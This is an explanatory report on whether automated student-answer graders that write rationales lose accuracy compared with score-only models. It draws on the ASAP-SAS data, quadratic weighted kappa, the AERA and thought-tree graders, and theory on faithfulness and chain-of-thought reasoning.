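# Do automated graders lose accuracy when they must explain their marks?

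## What automated graders do and how their marks and reasons are judged

Automated graders are programs that mark students' written work, from one-line science answers to essays of several hundred words. The field goes back to 1966, when Ellis Page published early work on scoring essays by computer. Most graders since then have given only a mark, but some newer ones, which use language models, also write out the reasons for it so that a student or an examiner can check them. In 2023, one of these newer graders agreed less well with human markers than graders that gave only a score, and its developers reported a trade-off between explaining marks and getting them right. The cause of the loss was unclear because the graders they compared also differed in other ways.

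### One question and two kinds of grader

Short-answer questions call for anything from a few words to a few sentences, and markers judge what the answer contains rather than how well it is written. Li, Gui and colleagues, who built the 2023 grader, reproduce the marking scheme for a typical question in *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment* (2023). The question asks students to list and describe three processes by which cells control what crosses the cell membrane. The scheme lists eleven key elements, which are points that a good answer might contain, such as that osmosis is the diffusion of water across the membrane, or that active transport uses energy to move a substance. It ends with the rubric, the written rules that turn the contents of an answer into a mark. Three key elements earn 3 points, two earn 2, one earns 1, and anything else earns 0.

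One student wrote "Osmosis, Is the movement of water across the membrain", and added that endocytosis moves things into the cell and exocytosis moves things out. The human mark was 1, apparently because the scheme's entries for endocytosis and exocytosis describe a mechanism (the membrane engulfs molecules, or a vesicle fuses with it), while the student gave only a direction.

A score-only model outputs only a mark, which for this answer would be a digit from 0 to 3. A rationale-producing model also outputs a rationale, a written justification of the mark. The model that Li and colleagues trained gave the answer 1 point. Its rationale was that the answer matched one key element, osmosis, and that the other two concepts were "incorrect or incomplete". ChatGPT gave the answer 2 points. It also credited endocytosis, but it didn't credit exocytosis because it said the student had not explained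 it. The student had actually explained both equally briefly. A teacher can find this mistake in a few seconds by reading ChatGPT's rationale, but with just the mark, the teacher would have only the student's answer to check.

### Encoders, decoders, fine-tuning and prompting

Modern graders start from a base model, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Three designs are common.

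An encoder, such as BERT or Longformer, a related model for longer texts, reads the whole text in both directions and turns it into a set of numbers. To turn an encoder into a grader, developers replace the layer that predicts missing words with a classification head, which picks a score from a fixed list. Ormerod and Kwako (2024), in *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor*, describe this as the prevailing method for both essays and short answers. This kind of grader cannot write sentences, so it is always score-only.

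A decoder, such as Meta's Llama or the models behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. It writes the mark as part of this text. A decoder used as a grader is score-first if it writes the mark before the justification, and reasons-first if it does the reverse.

An encoder-decoder model, such as T5, uses an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. Li and colleagues used LongT5, a version for long inputs, because the question, key elements, rubric and answer usually totalled more than 1,024 tokens. Their grader is score-first, meaning it writes the mark before the reasons.

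Developers can adapt any of these models by fine-tuning, which means changing the model's internal weights by training it further on examples of the task, such as marked answers. Ormerod and Kwako fine-tuned four open decoders, with a separate copy for each question. To save computing resources, they trained only a small set of added weights (60 to 100 million) and left the original billions unchanged. The decoders still took 18 to 38 times as long as BERT to mark the same answers. Ormerod and Kwako trained them to output scores and asked for explanations separately. A decoder can therefore also be a score-only model, so researchers can vary the output without changing the base model.

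In prompting, the user puts instructions, and perhaps some marked examples, into the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Li and colleagues tried ChatGPT with and without marked examples. Without them, it sometimes marked a 3-point question out of 5 or 12, or gave a range ("1-2 points") instead of a single mark.

### The answers that most studies use

Much of the short-answer research relies on one collection, ASAP-SAS, named after the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition for which the Hewlett Foundation put up $100,000. It drew 256 teams. *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (Higgins, Brew and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest description of the data. US state education departments supplied students' answers to ten questions in science, biology and English language arts. Grade 10 students answered nine of the questions and Grade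 8 students answered the other. Two human raters scored each answer on a scale of 0–2 or 0–3, depending on the question. The training portion contains 17,043 answers.

Work on rationales often uses questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. Li and colleagues chose them for their science content and because some of the other questions included graphs, which were hard to feed to a language model. All four have a 0–3 scale.

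| Question | Task | Average answer | What earns 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (science) | Say what else you would need to know to repeat an acid-rain experiment | 47 words | Three relevant pieces of information |
| 2 (science) | Draw a conclusion from a test of stretchy plastics and improve the test | 59 words | A valid conclusion and two improvements |
| 5 (biology) | Describe four major steps in protein synthesis | 25 words | Four key elements |
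| 6 (biology) | Describe three processes that control movement across the cell membrane | 23 words | Three key elements |

The data have flaws. Higgins and colleagues noticed a small number of answers that seemed to break off early but had very high marks. Li and colleagues found an answer to question 2 that reads, in full, "In conclusion trial any" and has a human mark of 2. No grader could give those four words that mark by applying the rubric, so graders neither can nor should match the human marks perfectly. Human markers also disagree with one another, more on some questions than on others.

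The companion collection, usually called ASAP, has 12,978 essays on eight topics. The average length ranges from 94 to 605 words depending on the topic, and the scales range from 0–3 to 10–60. Ormerod and Kwako point out that essay marks depend on organisation, grammar and the use of evidence, while short-answer marks depend on particular pieces of information and not on spelling. An essay mark is therefore harder to explain, because the rationale must justify a judgement about quality and cannot simply point to a missing fact. Results from one collection may not hold for the other.

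Both collections are old for the field, but researchers can use them to compare new systems with a decade of earlier ones. *Alice* (2026) introduces a large set of German short answers but also reports results for each ASAP-SAS question.

### How researchers score the graders

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers on which the grader's mark equals the human mark. Accuracy can make a grader look better than it is when one mark is much more common than the rest. F1 is calculated separately for each mark, and combines the share of answers given that mark that deserved it with the share of answers deserving that mark that received it. Macro F1 corrects for the imbalance by averaging F1 over all the marks, so that a rare mark counts as much as a common one. On question 5, for instance, a BERT grader that Li and colleagues trained was right about 84% of the time but had a macro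 F1 of only 46%, which means it did badly on the rarer marks.

Neither measure takes account of how far off a wrong mark is. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does, and it was the official measure of the 2012 competition. The formula is

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the human gave mark i and the grader gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the grader's marks were randomly shuffled among the answers, and k is the number of possible marks. The weight w grows with the square of the distance between the two marks. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Many papers multiply the figure by 100.

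Suppose a human and two graders mark ten answers on a 0–3 scale:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Grader B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both graders are wrong on answers 1 and 10 and right on the other eight, so each has an accuracy of 0.80. Both also have a macro F1 of 0.76. But A's errors are one point each and B's are two, so the squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for A and 4 + 4 = 8 for B. (The divisor (k − 1)² is in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it cancels.) Random pairing would give an expected total of 17 for either grader, because A gave each mark as often as B did. QWK is then 1 − 2/17 = 0.88 for A and 1 − 8/17 = 0.53 for B.

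That difference could determine whether a grader is used. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, cite a common rule that a grader needs a QWK of at least 0.70 against human marks. They also show how the measure can mislead. If two raters give three essays the marks 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, their QWK is 0.50. If both raters change the last mark from 3 to 4, QWK rises to 0.78, although they still agree and disagree on the same essays. QWK depends on the spread of the marks, so a QWK from one question is a poor guide to the QWK from another.

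The accuracy gap reported in the 2023 result therefore needs a strict definition. It is a score-only model's agreement with human marks minus a rationale-producing model's agreement with human marks on the same test answers. A positive gap means the score-only model did better.

### What a rationale is, and what makes one good

A rationale justifies the mark, while feedback tells the student how to improve. For the osmosis answer, a rationale would state that the line on exocytosis earned no marks because it left out the mechanism. Feedback might suggest reading up on how a vesicle fuses with the membrane. Researchers often use "feedback" for both. *Your Answer is Incorrect... Would you like to know why?* (Filighera, Parihar and colleagues, 2022) separates "verification", which is only a score or label, from "elaborated feedback", which explains where the answer went wrong. Its annotators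 had to explain the score but also avoid words such as "fail" that might discourage a learner, a concern that has no bearing on whether the mark is right. *Beyond Scores* (2024) describes a system that outputs a score, a label and "feedback", but it defines the feedback as text that explains the reasoning behind the score, which makes it a rationale.

A rationale can be good or bad in four separate respects. The first two are whether it identifies the correct key elements in the student's answer and whether it applies the rubric correctly to the elements it lists. A rationale can get either one right and the other wrong. For example, the rubric for question 5 gives 1 point for either one or two key elements. Li and colleagues showed the same student answer to several models. ChatGPT found one key element and GPT-4 found two, so at least one of them was wrong about the elements, but both followed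 the rubric in giving 1 point. Llama 2 also found two but gave 2 points, because it made up its own rubric in which every element earned a point.

The other two qualities are plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A grader might give the osmosis answer 1 point because the answer is short and badly spelled, then write that only osmosis matched a key element. That rationale would name the right element, apply the rubric correctly and sound convincing, but it would misstate why the grader gave the mark. This worry is realistic, since Page found in the 1960s that essay length correlates strongly with human ratings.

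Nobody can detect such a case by reading the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone acts on it, as when a judge relies on a model's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because they think no explanation will ever capture a model's workings completely. Measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and from utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user, and also tests whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable.

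Li and colleagues use "faithfulness" for what this report calls correct use of the rubric. They asked two annotators to judge the "faithfulness of rubric application", meaning whether the rubric, the elements in the rationale and the mark fit together.

### Who needs the reasons

What students need from a grader's reasons depends on the test. *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) points out that candidates in an exam that decides a grade want grounds to trust the mark and a way to find errors in it, while students doing practice work mainly want to see how their answers fall short. Teachers and officials who act on the results have to know whether the marks reflect the skill the test is meant to measure. Test designers want to see which features of an answer the grader responds to, so that they can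 fix the grader when those are the wrong features. Kim and colleagues argue that all these uses depend on faithfulness. They also report that several entries to a 2023 US competition in marking mathematics answers came close to human accuracy, but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability.

Exam boards and their regulators have the most to lose from a mark they cannot defend. AQA, one of England's exam boards, lists low explainability, unreliability and bias among the problems research has to address in its *Research Briefings AI* (2023). *The ethics of deploying large language models in high stakes automarking*, from Cambridge's exam organisation, treats explainability as one of its three main ethical issues. Ofqual (2026), England's exam regulator, sees promise in AI for training markers and checking their work, but does not allow it to be the only means of awarding a mark,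 because Ofqual's rules require human judgement.

Two of the 2023 study's authors worked at AQA, and the board paid for the lead author's doctoral studies. The study's rationale-producing model scored about 0.10 lower in overall QWK than its best score-only model. The researchers listed "a trade-off between interpretability and assessment performance" among the study's limitations and added that differences in base models and structures made the gap hard to close. The best score-only model was an encoder trained on human marks, while the rationale-producing model was an encoder-decoder trained on text written by ChatGPT. The 0.10 gap could therefore come from the need to write reasons, the choice of base model or the training data.

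## Theoretical reasons to expect a loss or a gain

Having to write a rationale could lower a grader's accuracy by weakening its training, tying it to one reading of an answer, or adding steps at which it can go wrong. It could also raise accuracy, because the extra text lets the grader do more computation and gives it more to learn from. Which of these effects can occur depends largely on whether the grader writes the mark or the rationale first.

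### What the order of mark and reasons implies

In a decoder, causal masking prevents earlier tokens from depending on later ones, as Wu, Morris and Levine explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). A grader that gives the mark first has therefore fixed it before writing any of the rationale, so cutting off the output after the mark would not change any marks.

The grader that Li and colleagues built in 2023 gives its score before it writes a rationale, so writing the rationale cannot have made the score less accurate. If the requirement to explain reduced accuracy, it did so during training, when the rationales helped to shape the model's weights. Otherwise, any loss of accuracy came from the base model or some other difference in training.

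This rule has two exceptions. First, a request for reasons in the prompt comes before the mark, so it can shift the mark even if the reasons come after. Second, some systems use beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs and picks the one with the most probable text overall. It could then pick a mark because its rationale is easier to word. Generating the rationale only after the mark is fixed avoids this second problem.

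When a grader writes its reasons first, the rationale becomes part of the input the model uses to choose the mark, so the quality of the rationale can make the mark more or less accurate.

### How training on rationales could weaken the marks

Fine-tuning usually minimises a loss, a measure of error, averaged over all the tokens in the target text. *VCORE* (2025) gives the formula as

L = E[ −log p(y | x) / |y| ],

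where x is the input, y is the target text, |y| is the number of tokens in it, and E is the average over the training data. The quantity −log p is small when the model gives the correct text a high probability. A score-only model that outputs one token puts the whole of this loss on the mark. If the target is one score token and 80 rationale tokens, the mark has a weight of 1/81, or 1.2%.

Real training targets can be more lopsided. On a set of mathematics problems, *DICE* (2025) reports an average of about 25 formatting tokens and 135 rationale tokens for each answer token, which gives the answer a weight of 0.6% in the loss. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, warns that the loss from the reasoning can outweigh the loss from a wrong answer.

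The fraction 1/81 overstates the problem because it is the weight on the mark, and the mark's share of the loss can be much larger. Grading rationales are repetitive. Many in the 2023 study begin with "This response describes" and then quote the student, so a model soon learns to predict most of the words. Suppose the loss averages 0.05 on each of the 80 rationale tokens, for a total of 4.0, and the model gives the correct mark a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The mark then accounts for about 15% of the total loss.

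A model with enough capacity and training could also learn both tasks fully, whatever the weights. Dilution matters when capacity or training runs short, or when developers choose which version of the model to keep by judging the text as a whole. Li and colleagues did something close to this when they saved several versions during training and kept the one whose rationales were most similar to the reference rationales according to sacreBLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. That version may not have been the one that marked most accurately.

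A simple remedy is to average the loss within each part of the output and then add the averages, so that a one-word label can count as much as a long passage of reasoning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) does this for a safety classifier that outputs its reasoning, a label and an explanation, and attributes the main benefit of its training method to this step. Training normally weights all tokens equally. *VCORE* gives a statistical justification for equal weighting, but it concerns the average error per token, whereas exam boards care about the error in the mark.

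Rationales could also make marks less accurate by competing with them for the model's internal calculations. The same weights produce both, and during training, errors on later tokens change the calculations at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues tested whether models sacrifice accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones. They trained some models normally and others without the influence of later errors. On an artificial task that required preparation, the normal models did well, while the others did little or no better than a model that always answered zero. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 showed little sign of this sacrifice, but it became noticeable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that planning also varies by task, extending well ahead when models had to find a path through a network but fading quickly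 when they produced text from a formal grammar. Competition between mark and rationale is therefore possible, but these experiments give no reason to assume it is large in a small grader.

### The likeliest mark and the best mark

Language models usually learn marks as if they were words. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that if the true score is 1, the standard training loss penalises a confident 5 no more than a confident 2. *REAL* (2026) makes the same criticism. Under QWK, the 5 would count 16 times as heavily as the 2.

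The mismatch also affects which mark the model outputs. Suppose a model gives an answer a 0.40 probability of deserving 0, a 0.35 probability of deserving 2, and a 0.25 probability of deserving 3. Ordinary decoding outputs the likeliest mark, which is 0. The expected squared errors are as follows:

| Mark given | Expected squared error | Chance of being exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.65 | 40% |
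| 1 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.40 × 9 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.95 | 25% |

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 to a mark of 0, 0.35 to a mark of 2, 0.25 to a mark of 3, and zero to a mark of 1. The expected mark is 0 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.45, so the whole mark with the lowest expected squared error is 1. A grader that chose 1 instead of the most probable mark, 0, would have lower expected accuracy but also lower expected squared error.

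The example is extreme. If the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 were 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, the expected mark would again be 1.45, but 1 would also be the most likely mark, so nothing would be lost. QWK also limits the benefit of choosing marks near the middle, because the disagreement expected by chance falls when the grader's marks cluster there. A grader that gave every answer a 1 might have a modest squared error, but its QWK would be 0.

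More importantly, score-only models can have the same fault. A classification head trained with the standard loss also treats all wrong marks alike and also outputs the likeliest one. The score-only models in the 2023 study were classifiers of this kind, so the choice between the likeliest and the expected mark does little to explain why they did better. It would explain a gap if the score-only model predicted a number on a continuous scale, or if its developers calculated the expected mark from its probabilities. They could do the same with a score-first model that writes rationales, because its probabilities for each mark are available before the rationale begins. (Regression-aware training, the method that Chiang and colleagues extend, builds the expected mark into the loss.)

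A reasons-first model can also lose information about uncertainty, because it normally writes one line of reasoning and then chooses a mark that fits it. In the example above, the uncertainty might come from a vague sentence that could show no, partial or full understanding. Once the model has written that the student shows no understanding, it may put almost all its probability on 0. An expected mark calculated at that point would also be close to 0 and would barely reflect the other two readings.

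If the model picked each reading with the probability it assigned to that reading, and then always gave the matching mark, its expected squared error would be 0.40 × 3.65 + 0.35 × 1.85 + 0.25 × 3.95, or about 3.10, much worse than the 1.75 from a mark of 1. Chiang and colleagues note that a developer can sample several lines of reasoning and average the scores, which would recover some of the spread but take more computation. Prompting experiments can test how far written reasoning narrows the spread.

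### How errors in the reasons add up

A reasons-first grader may judge each key element in turn and then apply the rubric. If it judges each element correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would judge four elements all correctly 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. With eleven elements, the number in the marking scheme for question 6, this would fall to 31%.

Getting an element wrong does not always change the mark. If the grader misses one element and wrongly credits another, the total stays the same. The rubric can also absorb an error, as on question 5, where one and two key elements earn the same mark. With four elements in play and independent errors, the chance of a correct mark depends on how many of them the student included:

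| Elements in the answer | Correct mark | Chance that the grader gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 2 | 68% |
| 4 | 3 | 66% |

Errors cannot cancel when an answer contains none or all of the elements, because every error on an empty answer is a false credit and every error on a complete answer is a miss. The grader marks an answer with two elements more accurately, mainly because it can miss one without changing the mark.

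The judgements may also not be independent, since bad spelling or muddled wording can cause errors on several elements at once. The same number of errors then affects fewer answers. If each of four judgements is right 90% of the time, the chance that all four are right ranges from 60%, if no two errors ever fall on the same answer, to 90%, if they always do. Many elements are also easy to rule out. A student who writes only about osmosis gives a grader little reason to credit pinocytosis, so accuracy is probably above 90% for most of the eleven elements in question 6.

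A score-only model faces much of the same difficulty, because it also has to respond to what the answer contains. But a reasons-first model has to turn doubtful evidence into a written yes or no before it gives a mark, which puts it at a disadvantage. A score-only model can combine weak evidence about three elements without classifying each one as present or absent. It can also use shortcuts such as the length of the answer, which may raise its agreement with human markers for reasons no examiner would accept. A score-first model can do both of these things too. Because it writes its rationale after the mark, errors in the rationale can't affect the mark, and the explanation can be wrong even when the mark is right.

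### Why writing reasons could improve the marks

The best-developed argument for a gain is that a model can do more computation if it writes out its reasoning before giving a mark. The language models used in grading are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps they can carry out one after another before they answer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing intermediate steps relaxes the limit, because the model can use each result in the next step.

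The benefit depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If their number grows in proportion to the length, they add a clear new ability, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. These results describe how the number of steps needed grows with the input's length, so they do not show whether an 80-token rationale is long enough for a given answer. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

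Marking a short science answer probably needs few intermediate steps. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without such steps within TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can test whether enough of their inputs are on. Counting key elements and comparing the total with a threshold fits easily within that class. A model can check an answer for osmosis and active transport at the same time, since neither check depends on the other. Extra steps should matter more for a long mathematical solution, where a marker has to check that each line follows from the one before.

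A model can also gain extra computation steps without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that do this by repeating internal calculations. A developer could give a score-only model the same advantage. A score-first model writes its rationale after the mark, so the computation spent on the rationale cannot improve the mark.

Rationales can help a score-first model during training because they carry information that marks lack. A mark on a 0–3 scale holds at most 2 bits of information, while a full record of which of the eleven elements in question 6 appear in an answer could hold up to 11. A model trained only on marks has to infer from many examples that osmosis earned the point and the spelling didn't matter. The extra information in rationales could be valuable with small training sets, and Li and colleagues had only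 1,023 to 1,438 training answers per question.

The extra information in a rationale helps only if it is right. ChatGPT, which wrote the rationales for the 2023 grader, treated endocytosis and exocytosis unevenly in one rationale. Training the grader on a rationale like that would teach it an inconsistent rule, even if the attached mark were correct.

Longer targets might also reduce overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance. They used 10,000 training conversations from each of six datasets, with either scores alone or scores and explanations as targets. Models trained with explanations had a lower loss on the test scores in all 18 combinations of dataset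 and quality. Models trained on scores alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data.

The content of the explanations seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Explanations of how confident the rater was worked about as well as explanations of the score, and some sequences of random words also helped. The extra tokens may have diluted the loss on the score and so slowed memorisation. If so, this would help a model that was about to overfit and harm one that had not yet learned to mark.

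However, Shah and colleagues provide limited evidence about student assessment. Their training and test scores were averages of twelve ratings by language models, and their main comparison used test loss, which depends on the probabilities a model assigns and does not measure agreement with human markers.

### Is a trade-off necessary?

A developer can always take the most accurate score-only grader and add a second model that writes a rationale for each mark. The marks stay the same, so adding the rationales does not change their accuracy. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues more generally that explanation methods that work on any finished model do not force a choice between accuracy and interpretability, but adds that the reliability of these methods is in doubt.

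In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and also argued against adding explanations to models that people cannot understand. Such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, Rudin argued, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could predict many of the first model's outputs from race and wrongly present race as the reason for them.

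The same thing can happen in grading, where a separate explainer can attribute a mark to a missing key element when the mark actually depended on the answer's length. Li and colleagues saw how readily ChatGPT produces reasons for a supplied mark when they corrected its rationales for use in training. ChatGPT had given one answer on the cell membrane 2 points, with the rationale that the student wrongly described an enzyme opening the membrane in active transport. When the researchers supplied a mark of 3, the new rationale gave credit for active transport and quoted the line about the enzyme in support. Such a rationale might be correct, but it is poor evidence of how another model reached the mark.

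Instead, Rudin proposes building models whose workings people can follow. Rudin argues that with limited data, many different models are often almost equally accurate, and that a large set of accurate models is likely to include an interpretable one. Rudin's evidence came mainly from structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records and credit histories. For example, in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

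This evidence does not apply directly to students' answers, because they are free text. But a list of the key elements in an answer is structured data, and the rubric that turns the list into a mark is a model anyone can follow. If a fully interpretable grader loses accuracy, it probably does so when it converts the text into the list.

Researchers replying to Rudin have mostly questioned how general the conclusion is. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) calls Rudin's resolution incomplete and misleading. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not easier to explain. Recent results on tabular data show a small loss in performance. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation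 Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how well models separated two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Complex models averaged 0.917, and an interpretable model that adds up the effect of each feature scored 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the difference to interactions between features, which the simpler model leaves out.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why studies can find a loss, a gain or no difference. They treat interpretability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose. The best model in the restricted set can never beat the best model overall. But training on limited data rarely finds the best model, and it may come closer when there are fewer models to choose from. Suppose the best possible grader is wrong on 10% of answers and the best interpretable one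 on 12%. If training falls short of the best by 6 percentage points in the full set and by 3 in the restricted set, the trained interpretable grader will be wrong on 15% of answers and the unrestricted one on 16%.

This analysis applies only when having to give reasons restricts how the grader reaches the mark. A model that gives the score first is not restricted when it marks. Its rationale, like one from a separate explainer, comes after the mark and may not reflect what produced it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can affect the mark, but the mark may still not depend on them. The grader is restricted when a fixed rule calculates the mark from its stated judgements. An exam board that requires this might lose some accuracy, depending on how well the grader can recognise the key elements in students' answers.

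## Whole systems compared on short science answers

Researchers at King's College London and AQA have built graders that explain their marks and compared them with score-only models on the same answers. On four public science questions, the accuracy gap between their best score-only model and their best rationale-producing model fell from about 0.10 in 2023 to less than 0.003 in 2024. On two smaller sets of private exam answers, the gap was still about 0.05. The base models and training data also changed between these systems, so the narrower gap does not show how much accuracy is lost by requiring explanations. A few of the group's experiments that held the base model fixed suggest that much of the early loss came from poor training rationales. According to KCL NLP's *AI for Education*, AQA has since 2022 funded the group's work on scoring GCSE science exams, which students in England usually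 take at 16.

### AERA: learning from ChatGPT's reasons

Li and colleagues named their 2023 grader AERA (Automated Explainable Student Response Assessment). They began by having ChatGPT mark every training answer and explain the mark. In the simplest of three prompts, they gave it the question, key elements and rubric, then asked what score the answer should get and why. In a longer prompt, they told it to name the key elements it had matched and the rule it had applied. In the third, they used example answers that came with marks and reasons from the examiners' training material.

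ChatGPT's marks agreed best with the human marks when the prompt included examples, with an overall QWK of 0.644. QWK was 0.570 with the longer instructions and 0.497 with the simplest prompt. On question 6, cutting the examples from five to one lowered QWK from 0.71 to 0.57. ChatGPT had to give reasons under all three prompts, so these results cannot show how well it would have marked without giving any.

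ChatGPT's marks were often wrong even with the best prompt, so the researchers corrected its output before using it for training. They sampled several rationales for each answer and, for each mark, added up the probabilities of the rationales that led to it. If ChatGPT was confident in a mark more than one point away from the human mark, they treated the human mark as a probable error. For example, one student asked how the group had measured the mass of the samples and how much of each sample to put in the vinegar. The human mark was 0, but ChatGPT gave the answer 2 points with high confidence, which fits the rubric better. Where the researchers trusted the human mark instead, they gave it to ChatGPT and asked for a new rationale to match.

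They then fine-tuned LongT5 on the repaired data to write the mark followed by the rationale. For comparison, they trained encoders to output only a mark.

| Grader | Output | Overall QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, student answer only | Mark | 0.816 |
| Longformer, with question, key elements and rubric | Mark | 0.811 |
| BERT, student answer only | Mark | 0.752 |
| AERA (LongT5) | Mark, then rationale | 0.716 |
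| ChatGPT, best prompt | Mark, then rationale | 0.644 |

AERA marked better than ChatGPT, its teacher model. This is not very surprising, because thousands of human marks had shaped AERA's training data, while ChatGPT had only a handful of examples in its prompt.

The reported gap of 0.10 is between AERA and the better Longformer. AERA trailed BERT by only 0.036 and did slightly better than BERT on questions 5 and 6. Replacing BERT with Longformer raised QWK by 0.064 without changing the kind of output, so the choice of encoder made a bigger difference than the switch from BERT to AERA.

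Giving Longformer the rubric did not help it. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier might be relying on incidental features of the answers instead of checking them against the key elements. The rubric may also have added no useful information. If the classifier was trained on one question at a time, as the group's later ones were, it saw the same rubric with every answer, so the rubric could not help it tell answers apart. It could learn the marking standard from the marks alone.

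### Why AERA fell short

Most of AERA's loss came from a single question. The table below shows each question's gap and the share of training answers that ChatGPT, using the best prompt, marked the same as the human.

| Question | ChatGPT's training marks that were right | Longformer QWK | AERA QWK | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 47% | 0.788 | 0.542 | 0.246 |
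| 5 | 67% | 0.806 | 0.764 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 69% | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.024 |

Question 2, on stretchy plastics, accounts for more than 60% of the total gap. Without it, the average gap would be 0.051. Across the four questions, the gap is steadily smaller where ChatGPT's own marks were more accurate. Four questions are too few to establish a pattern, and question 2 may just be hard, since both encoders also did worst on it. But a grader that learns from ChatGPT's rationales would probably lose the most accuracy where ChatGPT graded worst, and more than half of ChatGPT's original rationales on question 2 supported the wrong mark.

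Another of the group's tests supports this explanation. The researchers trained LongT5 on three of the questions and tested it on the fourth. On question 2, the version trained without that question's answers scored a QWK of 0.584, better than AERA's 0.542. On the other three questions, leaving out the question's own data lowered QWK by 0.04 to 0.13. AERA seems to have gained little from the rationales for question 2, and they may have made it worse.

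Ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, also show how sensitive AERA was to its training text. Overall QWK fell from 0.716 to 0.578 when they left out either of the two repairs. It was 0.612 when they made no repairs and discarded every answer that ChatGPT had marked wrongly, which removed 40% of the data. Discarding these answers beat either repair alone on three of the four questions, but on question 2 it left only 477 training answers, and QWK dropped to 0.24.

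They also fine-tuned LongT5 separately on the output of each of the three ChatGPT prompts, using only answers where ChatGPT's mark matched the human one. Overall QWK was 0.377 with rationales from the simplest prompt, 0.555 with those from the longer instructions and 0.612 with those from the prompt with examples. The first training set was smaller than the others, but the second and third were almost equal in size, at 3,169 and 3,121 answers. The spread of 0.235 among these three models, all of which write rationales, is more than twice AERA's gap to Longformer.

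These results suggest that better rationales could have closed some of the gap. They don't show how much would have remained, because measuring that would require a LongT5 trained on human marks without rationales. Li and colleagues did train a LongT5 that output only marks, but they trained it to predict ChatGPT's marks, not human ones, to test how much the rationales revealed about ChatGPT's marks.

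### Thought trees: one decision for each key element

The next system, described in *Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees*, had a different source of rationales. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that language models struggle to mark an answer in one step, so they broke the task into yes-or-no decisions. For each key element, they asked GPT-4 ten times whether the student's answer covered it, and used the share of "yes" replies as the probability that it was covered. GPT-4 also wrote a short reason for each decision.

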